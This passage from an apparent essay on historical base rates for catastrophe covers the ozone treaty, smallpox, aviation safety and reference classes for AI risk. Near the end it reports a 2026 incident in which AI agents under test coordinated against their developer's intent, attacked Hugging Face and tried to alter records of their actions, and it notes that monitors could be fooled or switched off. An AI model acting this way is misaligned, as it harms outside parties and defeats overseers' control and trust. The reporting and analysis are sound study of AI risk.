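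Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. At first the treaty required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. But governments could tighten the limits as evidence came in, and in 1992 they agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. Every country has now joined. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-destroying substances. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million to help poorer countries comply over the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier budgets.

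The ozone layer is recovering slowly. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that ozone outside the polar regions in 2017–2020 was still 2 percent below its 1964–1980 average. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 scientific assessment cited in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO. Single years are a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the US agency NOAA (2026) found that unusual winds around the South Pole made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years.

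The treaty also has gaps. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, and scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates the increase at about 13,000 tons a year and projects that continued emissions of 67,000 tons a year would delay the Antarctic ozone layer's recovery by well over a decade. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The treaty also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Governments had assumed that 0.5 percent of these would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that 3.6 percent typically leaks and that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery between the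 tropics and the poles by 6 to 11 years.

### Smallpox

Smallpox was a natural disease, so its eradication shows that rival governments can cooperate against a common danger, but not that they will give up a useful invention. Edward Jenner developed a vaccine in 1796, yet smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to the University of Pittsburgh. As late as 1967, about 15 million people caught it and two million died.

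In 1967 the WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox. Its teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient, so they did not have to vaccinate everyone. Center for Global Development's *How do we know* puts the cost at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or about $300 million in total. MLO's *WHO commemorates smallpox eradication* (2020) reports that eradication has saved well over $1 billion every year since 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, although Soviet weapons scientists were secretly working on the virus.

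Few diseases would have been as easy to eradicate as smallpox. No animals carried it, nearly every patient developed a recognizable rash, and one vaccination protected a person for years. Governments have found it harder to give up their samples of the virus. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, member states decided in 1996 to destroy the remaining stocks by June 1999. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold them, and WHO inspectors visited both between November 2025 and May 2026.

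### Air travel

In September 1908, an airplane flown by Orville Wright crashed near Washington and killed his passenger, an army lieutenant. Governments agreed on a system of international safety rules in the Chicago Convention of 1944, but most of the measured improvement in safety came later. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold drop.

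The improvement has continued, though it is now harder to see in any one year. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one per 4.8 million, slightly worse than the 2021–2025 average. Two crashes, one in India and one in Washington, accounted for more than 77 percent of the year's deaths on board, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*.

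Flying became safer because investigators worked out why planes crashed, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators then changed designs and procedures. With tens of millions of flights a year, even a rare fault eventually shows up, and a crash usually kills at most a few hundred people. Learning from accidents in this way works only if society can survive the failures and they happen often enough to study.

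### The 1963 test ban

In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the next month, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not sign a ban until August 1963. By then, fallout had contaminated milk and children's teeth in many countries. A US estimate from the 1990s was that the Nevada tests would eventually cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans.

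The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside. The treaty did far more to protect people from fallout than to slow the arms race. A UN scientific committee estimates that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout has dropped by about 95 percent since 1963. But about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have been underground, and two countries that did not sign kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

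### Leaded gasoline and carbon dioxide

In 1921, a General Motors laboratory discovered that adding lead to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Three years later, five workers at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research on whether its product was safe.

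In the 1960s, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people were carrying far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The United States began phasing out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to reduce other pollution. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel.

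Scientists have warned about greenhouse gases for even longer. In 1965, scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate, and in 1988 the UN set up a panel to assess the evidence. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly emissions of the gas from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since 1990. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the 2025 Belém climate talks (2026) notes that 2024 was 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times and that national pledges fall far short of the goals governments set in Paris in 2015. Many countries have cut their emissions and solar power has become cheap, so governments may still control the problem, but only after decades of harm.

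### Technologies held back before they did harm

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might infect people. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976, the US government turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as evidence suggested the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. By 1982, regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

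Many scientists badly wanted to do the experiments, so weak demand cannot explain this pause. But for most of the work it lasted only about seven months, and nobody had to abandon the technology. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers will accept a short delay and some extra precautions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a permanent ban.

Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted, but few people wanted to clone humans in the first place. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of people. Nearly 30 years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, included human cloning in a 2022 list of technologies that people have held back even though they could have been valuable. Low demand is the other explanation.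 Infertile couples had better options, and cloning a person would probably have meant many miscarriages and sick babies, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

Gene editing of human embryos, which more parents might want, lets us compare the two explanations. Scientists called for restraint in 2015, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. No wave of edited babies followed, so the restraint was real, but it did not stop one determined scientist. A single failure like this may be acceptable for gene editing, but it would not be for an invention that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone used it.

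### What the successes had in common

Writers who draw lessons from these cases often list five conditions: visible harm, few producers, cheap substitutes, compliance that others can check, and time to learn from failure.

| Danger | Visible harm | Few producers | Cheap substitute | Checkable compliance | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | From 1985 | Yes | For most uses | Mostly | Yes |
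| Smallpox | Yes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Air crashes | Yes | Few makers, many airlines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear fallout | Partly | Yes | Underground tests | Yes | Yes |
| Leaded gasoline | Not at low doses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide | Gradual | No | Only recently | Mostly | Limited |

Leaded gasoline met nearly every condition on this list and still took 97 years to eliminate. One company dominated production, and engineers in the 1920s already knew that alcohol could also stop engines from knocking. It mainly lacked visible harm. High doses visibly killed refinery workers, but low doses slightly reduced the intelligence of millions of children, which no parent or doctor could notice without careful measurements. The industry had little reason to look for such harm. By contrast, scientists at universities and government agencies did much of the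 research on CFCs, so independent science may matter as much as anything on the list.

Air travel became safe without a substitute technology. Airlines lose customers after a crash, and pilots are on board, so the people who control the risk have strong reasons to reduce it that sellers of leaded gasoline lacked.

Regulation can also lead to substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. Forecasters who expect a treaty only after cheap substitutes appear may therefore have the order backward. Where substitutes never appeared, governments made exceptions. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-destroying fire suppressant, because nothing else works well enough, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

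The best evidence for the list comes from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to cover them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Carbon dioxide causes the same kind of harm, and the same governments have negotiated over it for longer. But a limited number of factories make HFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels, directly or indirectly. This comparison suggests that the number of producers and the availability of substitutes matter a great deal, though six cases are too few to rank five conditions.

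Checking compliance also takes continued effort. At their November 2026 meeting, members of the Montreal Protocol discussed a persistent gap between countries' reported emissions of one HFC and the amount scientists observe in the air. They asked for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

### Famous successes and forgotten dangers

Nobody has compiled a list of dangerous technologies chosen without regard to whether they were brought under control. Writers choose the Montreal Protocol and the eradication of smallpox because they succeeded, which makes success look more common than it was. Suppose people had controlled 20 of 100 dangerous technologies, and history books described half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. A reader would find ten successes and eight failures and estimate the success rate at 56 percent, when it was 20 percent.

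A different bias hides successes, because when people prevent a disaster, it can look as if the danger was never real. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong that day, and many people concluded the problem had been a hoax. Countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often used software that American and British programmers had already fixed, so their experience doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

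Scientists can better estimate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals, because they understand the chemistry and can measure the result. In 2009, the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which emissions of these chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The assumption of uninterrupted growth may be too pessimistic, since some countries were cutting back before the treaty. Newman also made a more modest comparison that doesn't assume growth. He told NOAA that the 2026 ozone hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if these chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That difference is 10 to 19 percent of the hole's greatest extent that year.

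The ozone case is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument about self-destruction. Humanity noticed the danger and agreed to a treaty, but it had spent the decades before 1974 releasing a chemical that could have destroyed much of the ozone layer, and nobody had looked into the risk. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that the industry could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. Crutzen thought its use could have caused a severe ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for, and he concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky".

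### AI rules in late 2026

AI meets only some of the five conditions. A few companies build the most advanced systems, which should make regulation easier. But Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The number of people with similar technology can therefore grow quickly. Developers also have no cheap, safer substitute that could do the same work.

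The new state AI laws most resemble aviation safety, because they rely on reporting failures. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reports can help regulators learn from small failures, but they would not help if the first failure were catastrophic.

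Beyond the states, governments can enforce little. Six companies have promised the White House that they will form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), but the commitments are voluntary. In November, the UN secretary-general called for a global framework within a year. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also in November, but that it sets no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China signed it. A binding treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. Air samples exposed the illegal CFC-11, but satellite images of a large data center cannot show what the owner is training there.

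## Choosing historical comparisons for AI catastrophe

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so a historical prior for one has to come from other kinds of events. Earlier inventions are one possible comparison, since AI is also an invention. But if AI becomes more capable than people, a closer match may be the arrival of humans on continents where mammoths lived, or of Spanish soldiers in Mexico.

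Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary widely depending on the historical comparison used. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects dozens of possible base rates for the first 50 years after someone builds AI more capable than humans and sorts them into six reference classes.

| Reference class | What it estimates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Extinction | 0 | 67% |
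| Product defects | A serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Current AI systems | Extinction | 0 | 0.1% |
| Other feared extinction threats | Extinction | 0 | 0.06% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources that AI controls | 4.7% | 50% |

Freitas-Groff puts little trust in some of these figures. The 58.5 percent for product defects is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and a recall is much less severe than extinction. The figures for other feared threats are probably too low for AI, because that class includes asteroids and exploding stars, which cannot hunt for survivors as a hostile AI might.

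Critics of this method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which one a high or low estimate depends on.

### Earlier technologies

For the class of threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that someone could have feared would end humanity. None did. With Jeffreys' prior, which also served for nuclear war, n harmless inventions give the next one a chance of

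1/(2n + 2)

of causing extinction. The answer therefore depends on n. Grouping the inventions into about nine broad categories gives 5 percent, while counting some 81 of them separately gives 0.6 percent. A third method estimates the number of past threats from the share of today's emerging technologies that look dangerous. It gives about seven threats and a 6.3 percent chance. Someone who counted 1,000 inventions of every kind would get 0.05 percent.

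AI clearly belongs in this class, and less clearly in the others. But nine categories that did not cause extinction are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each had a 40 percent chance of causing extinction, there would be about a 1 percent chance that none did. Most of the 5 percent estimate comes from Jeffreys' prior, which starts at even odds before the first invention, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating the result as an upper bound. The class also mixes inventions that could have killed everyone with many that could not, and the harmless ones are poor evidence about the few dangerous ones.

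### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) explains why past inventions offer limited reassurance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, and it cannot put any back.

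Suppose one ball in 1,000 is black. There is a 90 percent chance that the first 100 draws are all safe, but a 63 percent chance that the next 1,000 include at least one black ball. In most fields, a risk this size would be manageable because people become more careful after the first bad result. Here the first black ball destroys civilization, so people have to estimate how many black balls there are without ever having seen one.

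The contents of the urn may also change. Inventors in 1700 could not have discovered nuclear fission or gene editing. If the dangerous balls lie near the bottom, we can infer almost nothing about them from a thousand safe draws from the top. A ball can also become less dangerous, as a simple recipe for a deadly germ does once good vaccines exist. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that one invention creates and another removes.

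Bostrom's main example is about the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, and a few people would have destroyed cities, even if nearly everyone else wanted peace.

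Bostrom concludes that humanity has avoided black balls, inventions that would by default devastate civilization, because "we have just been lucky". That is fair for nuclear weapons, since nobody chose the physics that makes them difficult to build. It goes too far as a claim about all inventions, because the record would look the same if no black balls existed. Bostrom leaves open whether any exist and argues only that nobody should be confident that none do. He also sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15 percent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

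Defenders of open technological progress accept the urn but argue that if every dangerous invention has an antidote in it, drawing slowly can leave people exposed for longer. If an urn holds one black ball and one antidote, drawing them one at a time gives a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes first, while drawing both together is safe. Similarly, if a new weapon carries a 1 percent risk of disaster each year until a defense arrives, the total risk is 39 percent over a 50-year wait and 22 percent over a 25-year wait. They also doubt that regulators can recognize a black ball in advance, and they fear that the worldwide surveillance Bostrom considers as a safeguard could lead to a permanent tyranny.

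This reply works best for dangers that build up slowly and have a known type of remedy, such as a new disease. More than 80 years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Faster invention also gives governments less time to respond, and they needed 13 years after the first warning to agree on limits for CFCs. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe soon after someone switched it on, a remedy that arrived a few years later would be useless.

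### Major historical catastrophes

Forecasters can also use past disasters, rather than inventions, as the comparison. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023). He defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people alive when it began, and a strict catastrophe as one that killed at least 1 percent in less than ten years. He collected Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He did not add genocides separately because most were part of wars already on the lists.

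The result was 85 catastrophes, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Of the 85, 17 counted as strict catastrophes. A draft of Steinhardt's article *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists them all.

| Cause | Strict catastrophes | Deadliest | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 8 | Great Famine in Europe, 1315–1317 | 1.7% |
| Epidemic | 5 | Black Death, 1346–1353 | 27.2% |
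| War | 4 | An Lushan Rebellion in China, 755–763 | 4.6% |

(Steinhardt's text gives five wars and four epidemics, but the list contains four wars and five epidemics.)

Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, or about two per century. Steinhardt found that catastrophes ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as common. By that rule, an event that kills 10 percent of humanity should happen about once in 500 years, which gives a 5 percent chance in the next 25 years.

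Few events support that 5 percent. Only the Black Death and the sixth-century plague of Justinian killed more than 10 percent of humanity, but some historians now think the earlier plague killed far fewer people. Two such events in about 2,000 years would give a 2.5 percent chance in 25 years. Both were natural diseases, so neither is an example of self-destruction. The rule also cannot extend to 100 percent, because that would imply a human extinction every 5,000 years, and our species has survived for at least 200,000.

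The older records are patchy as well. The rate of catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Famines show the same jumps, even though better farming should have made them rarer, so Steinhardt suspects that many earlier events are missing. He ran two tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900 and found no sign that the rate changed. Since about 1960 the rate has been much lower. The data include nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, and major wars fell from five to one. Steinhardt hopes that better food production has reduced famine for good, but is less confident that the decline in war will last.

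Steinhardt then asked what drives catastrophes. Many had several causes. In the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate pushed rodents toward towns, and famine had already weakened the people of Europe. After adding the extinctions of other species, he sorted the drivers into three groups:

- natural events that are huge from the start, such as droughts and volcanic eruptions
- organisms that copy themselves and meet victims with no defenses against them
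- groups of people who coordinate to take land, resources or power

To do harm worldwide, in other words, something must either begin on a global scale or have a way of reaching it.

New technology is not one of the groups. Steinhardt finds that none of the many technologies introduced since 1500 directly caused an event on the strict list. He therefore argues that an invention's risk can be far above the base rate if it resembles the drivers, but not just because it is new. Engineered germs, for example, copy themselves, and nuclear weapons make the worst wars worse. AI shares several features with the drivers. Software can copy itself and adapt to new data, AI systems could learn to coordinate in much larger groups than humans evolved to live in, and job losses could cause political unrest. Steinhardt expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance over 25 years, but acknowledged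 that it could also help prevent famines and other disasters.

The extra 10 points are Steinhardt's own judgment and cannot be derived from the list of drivers. He found the drivers by looking at catastrophes, which shows what catastrophes have in common but not how often things with those features lead to one. Most germs, armies and political movements never kill 1 percent of humanity. Whether technology counts as a cause of past catastrophes also depends on how one assigns blame. European ships carried smallpox to Mexico in 1520, and the two world wars would have been far less deadly without modern industry.

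Steinhardt himself also questions whether to measure the rate per year. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the 1,900 years before. If catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, there should be far more per decade now, but he sees no sign of that in the data.

### More capable species

Many arguments about AI compare it to the rise of humans, who became more intelligent than other animals and wiped out many of them. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 168 of the 493 mammal species heavier than 10 kilograms (34 percent) died out. At the normal rate of extinction, about 4 percent would have died out. Steinhardt follows researchers who think humans were the main cause and climate change contributed.

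Freitas-Groff gives this class more weight than any other, because most arguments about dangerous AI are arguments about intelligence and should apply to intelligent animals too. The 67 percent at the top of the range is the share of large-animal genera (groups of related species) that died out after humans arrived. Counting species instead gives 50 percent. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the 50 percent by eight gives about 6 percent for an average great ape, and dividing it by all 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent. Invasive mammals are another possible comparison, since they also bring new abilities to a place. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

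The answer also depends on how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to eliminate the mammoths and giant sloths, so if AI moved at the same pace, the risk in its first 50 years would be close to zero. Freitas-Groff considers a version in which AI does as much computation in 50 years as all humans did before those extinctions, and the whole loss happens within those 50 years. A forecaster who reaches 67 percent has therefore assumed that AI will be fast, that humans are the only relevant intelligent species, and that genera are the right unit.

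Even then, the figure is the chance that a randomly chosen genus of large animals would disappear. Humans are unusual among large animals because there are more than eight billion of us, on every continent, and we can anticipate the arrival of more powerful AI. Losses also varied by region. North America lost 66 percent of its larger mammal species but sub-Saharan Africa lost only 5 percent, probably because African animals had evolved alongside humans. Living alongside weaker AI systems may likewise give people time to develop defenses, but they would have to do so within decades, while African animals had hundreds of thousands of years.

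Steinhardt also explains why most predators and germs do not wipe out their victims. A predator that eats too much of its prey starves, and a germ that kills all its hosts cannot spread. Humans escaped this limit because they could eat many other things. He concludes that a species is in danger from a newcomer that does not need it. AI systems still depend on people to run power plants, make chips and repair data centers. By this reasoning, the danger of extinction should be much greater once machines can do that work. Base rates from the fossil record cannot show when that will happen.

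### Governments, companies and conquerors

Governments and companies are made up of people, but they dominate individuals and can do things no individual can, so Freitas-Groff treats them as the nearest existing equivalent of superhuman AI. The US government's spending equals 44 percent of the country's economic output, governments employ 18 percent of workers in developed countries, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. Freitas-Groff halves these figures by giving equal weight to a fast takeover and one too slow to matter within 50 years.

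Comparing AI to companies and governments suggests that it could come to control a large share of the economy without killing anyone. But people own companies, elect many governments and work in both, so it is unclear how much these organizations have taken from them. Governments also return part of what they collect in taxes through schools and pensions. Another difference is that organizations need people to function, while an advanced AI system might not.

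Freitas-Groff considered a harsher example, the disappearance of indigenous peoples, but left it out because much of it was absorption into other societies. Bostrom does include conquest. He describes the ships and weapons that let Europeans cross oceans as something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, although other people had invented them.

Nobody has compiled a list of all encounters between societies with unequal technology. Kemp's book has the closest thing to a count, with 35 of 202 states since 1816 ending violently, but many of those fell to neighbors with similar weapons. Writers on AI tend to pick the most lopsided conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic killed about six million people in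 Mexico, by Steinhardt's figures. A second epidemic killed nine million in the 1540s. Steinhardt notes that disease, not war, caused most of the deaths in the colonization of the Americas.

Better weapons were often not enough to take or hold land. Norse settlers with iron tools reached Newfoundland around the year 1000 and soon left, partly because of fights with the people who already lived there. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896. These failures are less famous than Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire, so a list of examples drawn from memory would make conquest look easier than it was.

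Still, this is the only class in which the losers could plan, negotiate and copy their opponents' tools, as humans could with AI. It also shows that a group can lose without going extinct. Tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today, but they have not regained control of the two continents their ancestors lost. If humanity permanently lost control to AI in the same way, that could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived.

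### The objection that nothing is comparable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all of these reference classes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they place forecasts on a spectrum. Coin tosses are at one end because past tosses are an excellent guide. Car insurance comes next, since an insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent with a different set of past drivers. Wars and revolutions are harder to forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reference class for human extinction through AI because it is too different from any past event.

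Their main objection is that the proposed classes don't address the central questions of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. The fate of the mammoths, for example, is irrelevant to both. They contrast AI with asteroids, where scientists can study thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how often larger ones should occur. They argue that without such data or a theory, a probability is only a guess, and governments should not restrict people's freedom because of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative lessons.

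The usual answer is that someone who refuses to choose a reference class still has a prior. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The law is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if no official writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also use an implicit scale. When the head of a US agency gave a 15 percent chance of AI doom and called it optimistic, they remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold near 1 in 7,000. A reader of their essay also pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the essay can conclude that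 restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

This answer only partly succeeds. A government may reject a law because it doubts that the law would work, not because it thinks the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor can also say that those who want to restrict others bear the burden of proof, a principle about fairness that does not require a probability estimate. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

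Historical comparisons provide some evidence about AI catastrophe. The record of inventions is evidence against the view that frightening technologies usually destroy their inventors, and the record of extinctions is evidence that a more capable newcomer can be deadly. But neither record gives the probability that people will build superintelligent AI or the probability that they will lose control of it. A forecaster has to estimate those separately, at present mostly from arguments about AI itself.

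### The AI incidents of 2026

Until recently, AI had no equivalent of the false alarms and close calls in the nuclear record. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated program would score them. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, so some details may be wrong.

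The incident supports both of historians' readings of nuclear near misses. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives the alarming one in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She was surprised by the number of agents, their willingness to take risks for one another, and their attempts to alter records of what they had done. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

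On the milder reading, the agents were pursuing a good score rather than power. Some readers of Cotra's article suggested that the agents were trying too hard to complete their tasks, and that OpenAI could have run the test on computers with no internet connection. An earlier review by METR (2026) partly fits this reading. METR found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their instructions when tasks were hard, but knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme steps to gain long-term power. Monitoring systems had caught many of the harmful actions, though some of these systems could be fooled or switched off.

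The nuclear cases suggest asking what stopped an incident and how many barriers were left. In 1979, officers checked a false alarm against other instruments, as they were supposed to. At OpenAI, the barrier between the agents failed. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended, but METR could not determine why so many ended at once, so this is poor evidence that a safeguard worked. But the agents were a long way from being able to kill anyone, and people still controlled the computers they ran on. The OpenAI incident is better evidence that companies can fail to contain their own systems than that such a failure would lead to catastrophe.

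METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), but as with nuclear close calls, a higher count alone barely changes the estimated risk of disaster. Freitas-Groff had already tried to extrapolate from the deaths linked to AI systems before 2023. A bell curve put the annual chance of eight billion deaths at zero and a heavy-tailed curve put it as high as 1 in 10,000, but none of the curves fit the data.

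Investigating individual incidents could be more useful than compiling a longer list of them. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers study the worst ones, including what the agents were trying to achieve and how their training led to it. Aviation investigators have worked this way for decades, but airlines are required to report crashes. Much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack depends on OpenAI's decision to give METR access.

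## How stories of decline and of progress distort forecasts

Some people saw the Hugging Face attack as a big step toward an AI takeover, and others saw software that tried too hard to pass a test. Which interpretation seems natural to someone depends partly on where they think history is heading. Declinism is the view that history is a slide toward ruin, while the progress narrative holds that history shows lasting improvement that people can expect to continue. People who believe either story tend to remember the cases that fit it, which can bias their prior before they calculate anything.

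### Spengler and Toynbee

The German writer Oswald Spengler published the first volume of *The Decline of the West* in 1918, as Germany was losing the First World War. He compared eight high cultures, including the Egyptian, the Chinese and the Greco-Roman, to living things that grow, flower and die over roughly 1,000 years. He thought Western culture began in about the tenth century and had passed its creative peak by 1800. Strongmen would rule it from about 2000, and after 2200 it would harden and decay.

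Spengler based his 1,000-year lifespan for cultures on only eight cases, and he chose when each one began and ended. Historians can date the end of the eastern Roman Empire to three different centuries, so a writer who is free to choose the dates can find a 1,000-year lifespan for almost any culture.

The British historian Arnold Toynbee compared 21 civilizations in *A Study of History*, published in 12 volumes between 1934 and 1961. He thought that a civilization grows while a creative minority finds answers to its problems, and breaks down when that minority runs out of answers and rules by force. In his account, invaders usually arrive after the breakdown. His theory is a precursor to the claim that civilizations destroy themselves, although he did not think the West was bound to fall.

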